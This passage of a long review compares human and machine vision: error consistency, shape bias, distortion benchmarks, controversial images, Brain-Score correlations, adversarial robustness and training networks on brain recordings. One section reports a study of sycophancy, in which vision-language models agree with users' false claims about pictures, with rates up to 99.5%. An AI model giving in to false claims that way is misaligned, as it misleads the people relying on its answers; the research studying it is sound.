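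Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed in 2020, removes this chance agreement:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the person and the model agree on 91% of the pictures, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both miss the same 11 pictures, and each misses another 9 that the other gets right. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only about 2. A score of 1 means that two observers miss the same pictures, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative score means that they overlap less than that.

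The measure records only whether each answer is right. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a boat, they count as agreeing.

Differences in accuracy also limit the score. If a person gets half the pictures right and a model gets 90%, they can agree on at most 60% of them, which happens when the person misses every picture the model misses. Chance agreement is 50%, so the score can be at most 0.2.

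Variation in difficulty can push the score up instead. Suppose half the pictures are clear and half are badly distorted, and both observers are right on 90% of the clear ones and 10% of the distorted ones. If their errors within each half are unrelated, they agree on 82% of all the pictures. Their overall accuracy is 50%, so expected agreement is also 50%, and the score is 0.64. The score is above zero only because distortion makes the task harder for both observers.

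### Outline, surface and arrangement

One of the best-known differences between human and machine answers comes from the 2018 study of repainted objects. It measured shape bias, which is the share of decisions that follow an object's outline, out of all those that match either its outline or its surface. Shape bias was far higher for people than for ResNet-50. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), all four networks in the study favoured texture, for example by labelling an aeroplane filled with clock faces as a clock. But a repainted object has no correct label, so the result shows a difference in preference rather than a mistake.

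Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran a related test that did have correct answers, and found that people and networks made mistakes in different conditions. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as they had for the intact shapes. When they altered the local contours instead, the networks could no longer classify the objects accurately, but people had no difficulty.

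More recent work disputes what a low shape bias means. The score is relative, so a model that recognises shape and texture equally well gets the same 50% as one that recognises both equally badly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids this problem with pairs of images made from the same local pieces, arranged to depict a different kind of object in each image. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Scores varied widely across the 86 models tested.

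*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the earlier conclusion that these networks favor texture. It suppresses one kind of cue at a time, rather than setting shape against texture, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Models trained with both pictures and language came closest to people. Models trained on everyday photographs, satellite images or medical scans relied on different cues, so a preference for one cue depends at least partly on the training images.

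*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that many tests use only an object's outer contour as a shape cue, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. The study therefore uses 120,000 images of three-dimensional models with substituted textures, seen from many angles.

The weakness with overall shape still appeared in a much larger set of networks. In a study published in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of very different designs and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report on the study, describes how they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes and others into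 patches of texture, such as fur, with no visible outline. In a further condition, they filled the picture with many small objects, which preserved the objects' inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. They also seem to have made some errors that people don't make. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen*, which appears to cover the same research, mentions that AI sometimes mistakes manipulated images for crossword puzzles. Part of the gap may come from experience, since people grow up with road signs, shadows and cartoons, while most training photographs show objects with their surfaces intact.

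### Better than people at distorted pictures

Distorted photographs allow a broader comparison, because they produce errors in both people and models. In 2021 Geirhos and others compared 52 models with people on such images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) summarises their main result, that the models trained on the most data made the most human-like errors. This suggested that training on more images might close the gap between models and people without any deliberate effort to imitate human vision.

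But models trained on pictures from the web may have had practice at the test. Web images include plenty of blur, noise and compression damage, which are the distortions that older benchmarks used. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur online, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories:

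- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of squares in a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photographs.

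Nineteen students each judged 600 images in a dark booth. They saw each one for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a bonus for high accuracy. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the same categories, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. The best models did better than the best people on four of the six distortions. The last column gives the highest score among the 18 models with detailed results:

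| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Each participant seems to have judged only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six people. A larger group would probably have included someone better, which could change the result for vertical lines but is very unlikely to change the one for the luminance checkerboard.

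The models mostly did not make the same errors as people here. At the highest strength, stickers hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that successful models identified it from the background visible between the stickers. People outperformed every model at the highest strength of vertical lines. Older networks fell short of people more broadly. A standard ResNet-50 scored an average of 19.9% across all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person.

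People also failed to use a lot of the information in these images. When the researchers trained one large model on the six distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, far above the best person's 55.3%. The reverse happens with metamers, where a model has discarded information that people need.

Error consistency between people and the models remained low. Li and colleagues give the range as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another, and note that it matches the 2021 range. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that higher accuracy on such tests may now indicate that a model is less human-like.

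The error consistency scores support this less firmly than the accuracies do. The most accurate model got 67.5% of the images right overall and people got 47.0%, so their errors could not have matched completely, and the model's error consistency with people could not have exceeded about 0.6. For the ResNet-50 the limit was about 0.44. Each participant also saw different images, which left only one human answer per image and no way to calculate how consistent two people would have been with each other, so a score of 0.4 might be far below the human level or fairly close to it.

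The scores may also be too high. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model's answers with the full list of human answers, which mixes mild and severe distortions. If they did not analyze each distortion strength separately, some of the consistency could arise because severe distortions are harder for both people and models.

### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

The most capable current models take both pictures and text and answer in words, so researchers can ask them to do much more than name an object. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 elementary questions, some about pictures and some purely verbal. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

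The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the variations as changes to the wording, objects or layout. The families therefore test a kind of invariance, since a person who can count one set of mugs can usually count another.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model got credit for a family only if it was consistently right across it, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Occasional random errors would produce much of this drop. A model that makes such errors and is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

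These failures differ from the ones that metamers reveal. A network that has discarded the information it needs to recognise a cat will fail however often it tries. But the five best models all scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the human ability but did not use it reliably. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with verbal and symbolic ones, which suggests that the models have trouble taking in the picture rather than reasoning about it.

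The exam can't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. They also chose questions for which a failure would look absurd. They required that a majority of people could do each task, and someone listing the colours of letters in a neon sign might occasionally slip too.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) applies similar rules to purely visual questions, in areas such as tracking objects, reading text and understanding space. Its developers required every question to have a single answer that people can find by looking, without specialist knowledge, and then filtered the questions to keep them challenging for the models under test. Benchmarks built this way can reveal human abilities that models lack, but not human errors that models avoid, because they exclude questions that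 most people get wrong.

### Pictures that make two models disagree

Two good models give the same answer for most pictures, so those pictures can't show which model is closer to people. Controversial stimuli are images made so that two models disagree. Researchers can then compare each model's answers with people's, since at least one model must differ from any answer a person gives.

Tal Golan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with handwritten digits and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. When they set a standard model against a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one, but the images that set two robust models against each other often showed nothing people could recognise. Such images reveal a mismatch, but they are a poor test of where a classifier's boundary between lions and dogs lies, because classifiers aren't trained to tell lions from meaningless patterns.

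Reznik and colleagues, who include Golan, solved this problem in 2026 by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. They used four classifiers trained with an epsilon of 4: two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two self-attention networks, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each picture, they assigned one category to each of two classifiers, for example "lion" to the first and "golden retriever" to the second. A program then adjusted the 130 numbers that control the generator to minimise

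loss = −log P₁(lion) − log P₂(golden retriever)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their assigned categories. If both probabilities are 0.99, the loss is 0.02. If one of them drops to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6, so the search succeeds only when both classifiers are confident and they contradict each other. Like the search by Tausani and colleagues, the program worked without gradients, so it needed no access to the classifiers' inner workings.

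The researchers used eight categories, including a frog, a race car and a container ship. They kept the three most controversial pictures for each of the six pairs of classifiers and each of the 56 ways to assign a pair two different categories, 1,008 pictures in total. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures with no time limit and reported for each choice whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

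The participants mostly agreed on what the pictures showed. The table compares how well the models predicted an individual's choice with how well the majority of the other people who saw the same picture did:

| Judgments | Models | Other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Four classifiers, pictures made with them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Same, only pictures on which all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% |
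| Same, only answers that people called certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| 17 other robust models, all pictures | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

The design fixed the four classifiers' average at about 50%, but one of them could still have scored much higher. If one had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues used simulated participants to confirm that a classifier with human-like boundaries would have scored 85.5 to 87.9% on the same pictures. None of the four came close, and the second and third rows show that ambiguous pictures and hesitant participants don't explain the shortfall.

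The researchers also checked whether the models' confidence followed people's, using a score from −1 to 1 that gives more weight to strong preferences. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15 on pictures made with them, slightly but reliably above zero. The two self-attention networks' scores were not reliably above zero.

On pictures made with the other three classifiers, each of the four matched people's choices 64.6 to 72.0% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from errors specific to each classifier. The rest was more general, because the 17 models not used in the search also remained well below the human level. These models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. If they had shared a machine-like set of boundaries, they would have agreed with each other more. However, the researchers had selected pictures that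 divide robust models, which would lower the agreement between models.

Among the 17 models, neither a model's size nor its accuracy with or without an attack reliably predicted its agreement with people. The strongest correlation was only −0.31, though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship.

Adversarial training would not be expected to fix this, because these pictures differ from any training photograph by much more than 4 steps per pixel. People still recognise most of them consistently, so the robust models lack a human ability on images outside the range covered by their training. This is compatible with the finding that people respond to perturbations produced by robust models. Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers built from image generators might do better, since earlier work found that such classifiers make errors similar to people's.

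The study covers only eight categories and one kind of robustness. It also uses existing models that differ in many ways at once, so the results can't show which differences in design or training bring a model closer to people.

### An illusion that affects only primates

All these comparisons treat each image separately, but what people see also depends on what they have just seen. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes York University research on illusions that make an object appear somewhere it is not. During the illusion, the representation of the object's position shifted in primate brains but not in the artificial networks. This appears to be the same research as Yakubovskaya and colleagues' study of object position in IT cortex.

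In this case the networks did not make the human error, and their representation stayed closer to the object's real position. Neuroscience News attributes the difference to computations in the brain that depend on recent history. A standard image classifier gives the same response to a picture whatever came before it, and making it more accurate or robust would not change that. The usual neural benchmarks are also unlikely to detect the difference, because they average a neuron's responses over many showings of the same image, which removes most of the effect of what came before each showing.

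Monkeys and people don't always give the same answers either. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses evidence that monkeys can learn many rules for sorting pictures, such as living things versus objects, and apply them to new pictures. They fail when the categories depend on human culture, so their behaviour is closer to that of networks trained only on images than to that of people. Most of the single-neuron recordings that researchers use to judge whether a model is brain-like come from monkeys. A model could therefore match those recordings perfectly and still make mistakes that no person would, because people rely on culture as well as vision to categorise pictures.

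## Comparisons across many models

If brain-like activity leads to human-like behaviour, models that score high on one should tend to score high on the other. Researchers can check this using Brain-Score's existing results for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. They usually calculate the correlation between two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.3 means that one score accounts for 9% (0.3²) of the variation in the other.

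### What a correlation can hide

Two scores can rise together because both depend on something else. Suppose that, across models, neural and behavioural scores each correlate at 0.8 with accuracy and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, even though raising a model's neural score would not improve its behavioural score. Newer models also tend to be larger, more accurate and trained on more images, so it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible for higher scores.

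The result also depends on which models are in the sample. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and prediction of IT responses, which was weaker among the best models of the time. Across 104 models on Brain-Score, they found that the trend had reversed, and the most accurate models were worse at predicting IT. They found the same with 135 models and new recordings from two monkeys. Training without labels or for adversarial robustness made no difference.

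Both results can be right, because learning to recognize objects may make a weak model more like IT, while further gains in accuracy may come from features that IT lacks. In the new recordings, neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, but the best-fitting units of highly accurate models often responded to the background. If this explanation is right, the correlation between accuracy and similarity to IT would be positive in a sample with many weak models and negative in a sample of strong ones.

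Significance tests also assume that the models are independent, although many are variants of one another. With 42 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 5% level. That threshold rises to 0.44 with 20 models and 0.58 with 12. A collection of 42 models that includes many near-copies may carry no more information than 20 independent ones, so a test that treats all 42 as independent will produce significant results too easily.

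### Measures that disagree

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, checked whether 69 alignment measures agree with one another. Among 80 models with results on all of them, the average correlation between two measures was only 0.198. Behavioural measures agreed well with one another, especially when they used the same images. Correlations between neural and behavioural measures were low and sometimes negative.

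They added two measures from outside Brain-Score. The first was how well a model predicts which of three photographs people will pick as the odd one out. Scores on this behavioural test correlated more strongly with the V1 benchmarks than with the IT benchmarks or the other behavioural ones. The second compared the parts of an image that matter to a model with the parts that matter to people, and it did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

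This second analysis covered 42 models, including 13 variants of the network MobileNetV2, six of BiT-S and six of AdvProp-EfficientNet. Counting each family once would leave 20 models. Ahlert and colleagues set a strict threshold because they compared many pairs, but that does not correct for related models. Even so, most of the correlations weren't significant, and the link between odd-one-out choices and V1 is tentative.

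Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment has several dimensions, assuming that the measures are sound. Noise could also explain part of the disagreement between the measures. If half the variation in each of two scores is noise, even a perfect underlying relationship will appear as a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation of 0.198 is low enough that noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but it may make the dimensions look more separate than they are.

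The disagreement affects any study that uses Brain-Score's overall score to measure how brain-like a model is. Behavioural scores varied more than neural ones, so they accounted for 95.25% of the variation in the overall score, compared with 33.33% for neural scores (the two shares overlap). The two top-ranked models ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores alone.

A model can look human-like on one task and no more human-like than most on another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on four tasks. The models named objects from filled silhouettes, picked the odd one out among colours and among objects, and counted the colours in a field of dots. Rankings of the models by human-likeness had correlations between 0.15 and 0.62 for any two tasks.

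On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the ten people who judged the same images. Only four of those 34 matched the level of error consistency that people had with each other, and the other 30 typically reached about 78% of it. The four were all closed models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so a model can be more accurate than people and still share their pattern of errors. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38. The test used only 80 images, so the ranking among the leaders is uncertain.

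De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, looked for a relationship between Brain-Score results and the perception of texture. They used 5,640 photographs that people had labelled with 47 words such as "striped" and "bumpy". For each photograph, they recorded which of a network's features tended to be active together, then used a program to sort the photographs into 47 groups on that basis. The best groupings recovered about half of the information in the human labels.

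A network's success at this correlated at −0.165 with its neural score and −0.029 with its behavioural score, and neither correlation was significant. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that there is no connection, but they tested only 12 networks, ten of which came from three families. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% interval for the neural correlation would run from about −0.67 to 0.45, which rules out a very strong positive relationship but not a moderate one.

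### Behaviour improves after neural scores level off

Existing models differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, reduced this problem by training more than 600 models themselves and varying network size and the amount of data separately. Some models saw one photograph per category, and others saw all of ImageNet or of EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The researchers scored the models on V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on whether they confused the same objects as primates did in a set of 240 images. They fitted these curves:

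behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the behavioural score approaches 1 while the neural score levels off at 0.48. Ten times as much computation removes only about 13% of the remaining gap between the behavioural score and 1, and halving that gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested, and perfect behavioural alignment lies far outside that range.

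Behavioural scores kept rising with accuracy at naming objects after the neural scores stalled, which suggests that human-like behaviour does not depend on an ever closer match to the brain. Learning to recognize objects is probably a shared cause that raises both scores at first and later only the behavioural one. The gains from more computation were largest for behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Networks trained without labels showed the same split between behavioural and neural scores.

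A short period of adversarial training also improved alignment, but only about as much as one would expect from the extra computation, since the models stayed on the curves that Gokce and Schrimpf had fitted to ordinary training. Convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores even before training. Self-attention networks needed much more data to catch up, but with enough data the designs converged on similar scores.

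These results do not show that the brain's representations are irrelevant to behaviour. Linear prediction of neural responses may miss the improvements that matter, since models with equal neural scores can have very different invariances. The behavioural test is also narrow, because it measures which objects a model confuses with each other, and a model can improve on that without sharing people's errors on silhouettes or distorted photographs. This may explain why behavioural alignment follows accuracy so closely here but much less closely in Athreya and Malladi's work. The sample here also differs from theirs in including networks trained on one photograph per category, which strengthen the correlation because they will be both inaccurate and unlike people.

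### Are more human-like models harder to attack?

People are largely unaffected by small adversarial perturbations, so models that resemble people more closely might resist them better. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this with the models and benchmarks on Brain-Score. The first version of the paper covered 118 models and 106 benchmarks, and the published version covers 144 models and 105 benchmarks. Each model was attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three follow the slope of the network's error, as most attacks do, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs.

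The researchers used attack strengths (epsilons) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, well below the 4 that is common in tests of robust models. Most models on Brain-Score have no special protection, so a stronger attack would have reduced nearly all of them to zero accuracy, leaving nothing to compare. The table shows what share of the variation in accuracy under attack each average score accounted for. The "engineering" benchmarks measure ordinary performance, such as accuracy on clean and distorted photographs.

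| Average score | First version, highest share | Published, epsilon 0.25 | Published, epsilon 0.5 | Published, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% (not significant) |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 5.7% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Engineering | 27% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% (not significant) |

The relationships were weak in the first version and became weaker with more models. Ordinary performance was the best predictor of robustness to the mildest attack, which suggests that accuracy is a shared cause. A model can hardly name more images correctly under attack than without one, so an accurate model starts with an advantage. That advantage matters less as the attack gets stronger, and the correlations weakened too. At an epsilon of 1, no average score was a significant predictor.

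Some individual benchmarks did better. At an epsilon of 1, the best neural predictor of robustness was a benchmark that compares a model's activity with V2 neurons' responses to natural textures. Benchmarks for V4 and IT predicted robustness best against weaker attacks, and those based on fMRI tended to correlate negatively with it. The strongest behavioural benchmarks were two groups that test whether a model has as much trouble with distorted silhouettes as people do. These predicted robustness mainly against the mildest attack. Among the engineering benchmarks, measures of shape bias held up best as the attacks grew stronger.

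Hoak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that human-like use of shape and texture makes models more robust. That is plausible, but they examined 105 benchmarks at three attack strengths, and about 16 of the 315 resulting correlations would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Their chart of the correlations has a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, so even the best single benchmarks probably account for less than a fifth of the variation.

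Some of the patterns also changed between the two versions. In the first, neural benchmarks had fairly stable positive correlations with robustness as the attack grew stronger, while engineering benchmarks varied widely. In the published version, the reverse was true. The researchers had added models and switched from ordinary correlations to rank correlations, but a reliable pattern should hold despite both changes. The V2 texture benchmark and the shape-bias measures were among the strongest predictors in both versions, so those results are more credible than the rest.

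Adversarial training could still explain the link between alignment and robustness. Hoak and colleagues mapped models so that those with similar benchmark results were close together. The robust models formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. The researchers conclude that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness. However, their sample included adversarially trained models, and if these make up most of the cluster, the training may have produced both the robustness and the distinctive benchmark results. Feather and colleagues' comparison of robustness with metamers had a similar problem, because most of the correlation came from the gap between robust models and all the others.

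The study also leaves out the seven VOne models, which would have been especially relevant. Their first stage simulates area V1, as in the VOneAlexNet from the metamer experiments. AutoAttack could not run on them because their first stage alters or masks the gradients that most attacks follow. An attack on such a network can fail to find harmful changes that exist, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

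Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier reports may therefore have overstated the VOne models' robustness. The concern is reasonable, but a failed test doesn't show how robust the models are. The exclusion removed the only models in the sample built to imitate a visual area, so these correlations can't show whether such a design helps.

### Early visual cortex and false claims

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, extend the question to models that discuss pictures in words. These models often give in when a user insists on something false, a tendency known as sycophancy. The researchers asked whether models with more brain-like vision are less likely to give in to false claims about what a picture shows.

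The researchers tested 12 open models. To measure brain alignment, they tested how well the activity of each model's vision component predicted eight people's fMRI responses to photographs of natural scenes. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model 6,400 false claims, for example that a clearly visible dog was not there. If the model disagreed, they applied more pressure in a second message. They counted agreement at either stage as giving in, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 99.5% across models.

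Overall brain alignment had no significant relationship with sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). Shah and colleagues then examined six groups of brain regions separately. The correlation was strongest for early visual cortex, defined here as V1 to V4, at −0.441, and ranged from −0.244 to −0.064 for the other five groups. They call the early visual result reliable and suggest that accurate low-level vision helps a model resist false claims.

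The statistics don't support that much confidence. When the researchers shuffled the sycophancy scores at random, 7.1% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as negative as the real one. That misses the usual 5% threshold even if early visual cortex was the only region they had planned to test. If all six regions count, the standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by six, to 0.83%, far below 7.1%.

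Shah and colleagues rely more on a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the 12 models. It gave a 95% interval from −0.740 to −0.031, which just excludes zero. But this interval does not account for the six regions, and bootstrap intervals can be too narrow with a sample this small. A common formula, applied to the same correlation and sample size, gives an interval from about −0.81 to 0.18.

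They also point out that the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, and they put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.001. That figure is correct only if the 12 results are independent, but any two of them share ten models, so a correlation of −0.441 will usually stay negative when one model is removed. The correlation weakened to −0.325 without PaliGemma2-10B, which had both the lowest early visual score and the highest rate of giving in.

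Shah and colleagues also divided the false claims into five types, which gave 30 pairs of region and claim type. One pair, early visual cortex and claims that a visible object was absent, was significant before correction (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). One or two such results are expected by chance in 30 tests. Correcting for all 30 would require p below 0.0017, and the researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't survive correction.

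Even 12 may overstate the number of independent models. Two models from Liquid AI gave in at identical rates, both at first and under pressure. A third model, from Salesforce, had the same first-stage rate, 80.7%. These matches may mean that the models responded to the wording of the claims, or that the scoring program treated their answers alike, regardless of what was in the pictures. One of the Liquid AI models is also listed as having 8 billion parameters, but the appendix identifies it as a model with 450 million, which weakens the paper's comparison of sycophancy with model size.

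Differences between closely related models suggest that something other than vision matters more. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest early visual score, 0.362, and gave in 73.1% of the time. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored slightly lower, 0.340, but gave in only 8.5% of the time. Shah and colleagues attribute such differences largely to how developers train the language component to handle disagreement. To test whether early visual alignment has its own effect, they propose training a model's vision component to match early visual cortex more closely and then repeating the false claims.

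## Training models on brain recordings

The kind of experiment that Shah and colleagues propose can test causation, which correlations across existing models can't. Researchers train two copies of the same network on the same photographs, one normally and the other with an added objective of matching brain recordings. If the second copy reliably agrees better with people, or resists attacks better, the added objective must be responsible. The improvement may still not come from the brain data itself, since an extra objective can change a network for reasons unrelated to the brain.

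### Adding the brain to the training objective

The usual method adds a second term to the loss that the network learns to reduce:

total loss = task loss + α × brain loss

The task loss measures how badly the network names objects, the brain loss measures how far its activity is from the recordings, and α sets how much the brain loss counts. One way to define the brain loss is to give the network a second output layer, which must predict the brain's response to an image from the same features that the network uses to name it. Another is to compare pairs of images. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, an early experiment with recordings from mice:

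brain loss = [arctanh(s_network) − arctanh(s_brain)]²

Here s is the similarity between the responses to two images, from −1 to 1. Arctanh stretches the ends of that scale, so a network with a similarity of 0.9 where the brain has 0.8 gets about 14 times the penalty of a network with 0.1 where the brain has 0.

Networks often train on a million photographs or more, but an animal or a person in a laboratory sees only a few thousand, and the recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore often train a separate network to predict the brain's responses, and use its predictions as the training target. In the mouse experiment this step was essential, because training on the raw recordings did not make the network as robust.

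These experiments need several controls. Any second task constrains a network somewhat, so researchers also train copies on random targets. The recordings' statistical properties might help even without information about the images. Shuffling the recordings, so that each image is paired with the response to a different one, keeps those properties but removes the information. Brain data might also just teach a network to ignore fine detail, so researchers need to compare it with a network that learns to ignore as much detail without brain data. Finally, a network can look robust because the attack was weak. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, point out that one-step attacks like that of Goodfellow and colleagues can greatly overestimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a network.

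### Robustness gains from mice, EEG and fMRI

In the 2019 experiment, mice on a treadmill watched 5,100 different grey photographs for half a second each, while the researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in area V1. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures and to match the similarities between images found in the mouse recordings. With the strongest random noise added to the pictures, this network was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. Shuffled similarities and similarities from another image classifier also helped, but less than the mouse data. The comparison with the other classifier is especially useful because its similarities are meaningful but don't come from a brain.

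The 2023 study measured the smallest perturbation that would make a network put each picture in a chosen wrong category. The average size of that perturbation (epsilon) was 3.09 for a network trained with mouse brain recordings and 1.34 for an ordinary one. For a different network design, trained with recordings from monkey V1 on other pictures, the average was 2.64, compared with 1.93 for its ordinary counterpart. Both brain-trained networks were slightly less accurate on unperturbed pictures. The mouse data produced the larger gain in robustness, although mice see much less sharply than monkeys or people. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but this is a first hint that the robustness may not come from resemblance to human vision.

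Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used human electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheap and has precise timing, but gives only a rough idea of where a signal comes from. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to name the objects and to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over one second. The network also learned how to weight the two tasks:

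total loss = L₁ / (2δ₁²) + L₂ / (2δ₂²) + log δ₁ + log δ₂

L₁ is the error in predicting EEG, L₂ is the error in naming objects, and the network adjusts δ₁ and δ₂ along with its other weights. A task with loss L adds the least to the total when δ² = L, and it then adds ½ + ½ log L. Halving either loss therefore lowers the total by the same amount, so neither task dominates just because its errors are larger numbers.

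The study trained 24 designs for the EEG branch separately on data from each of ten people, with three random starts per person, for a total of 720 models. It measured gains in accuracy under three attacks that search over many steps, averaged over a range of attack strengths. The gains depended heavily on the design. One design whose EEG branch drew on the last two blocks of the ResNet-50 gained 8.0, 4.4 and 7.6 percentage points under the three attacks. A similar design that used only the last block gained 1.9, 1.2 and 1.3 points.

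Models that predicted EEG better, especially between 90 and 140 milliseconds after the image appeared, also gained more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. But these models differ in design, and a design that lets the EEG task reshape more of the network could improve both EEG prediction and robustness. The controls, which used shuffled or random signals, are more informative. In the most robust design, real EEG improved robustness most, but the control signals also improved it somewhat, so part of the gain does not depend on what the brain represents. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their models fall short of the best defences.

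The clearest evidence that the content of brain data matters comes from fMRI. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used the responses of one person who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs. They trained seven copies of a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories, guiding each with responses from a different visual area, from V1 to the temporal-occipital region TO. Areas later in the visual pathway generally made the network more robust. V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, three later areas helped more still, and TO helped most.

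The ranking held under five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, and a similar ranking appeared with data from three other people. The ranking also held when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions. Networks guided by an untrained predictor, or by predictions for the wrong images, were about as vulnerable as the ordinary network. In the mouse and EEG results, by contrast, shuffled data helped somewhat.

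All seven guided networks had the same kind of extra task, so the extra task alone can't explain why some areas helped more than others. Shao and colleagues say that data quality could explain why TO helped most, since its signal was the most reliable of the seven and the easiest to predict. TO is known mainly for its response to motion, so it is surprising that it helped most with recognizing objects in still photographs. The study also lacks a control like the one in the mouse experiment, in which a network learns from another trained classifier instead of a brain.

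### Do brain data just remove fine detail?

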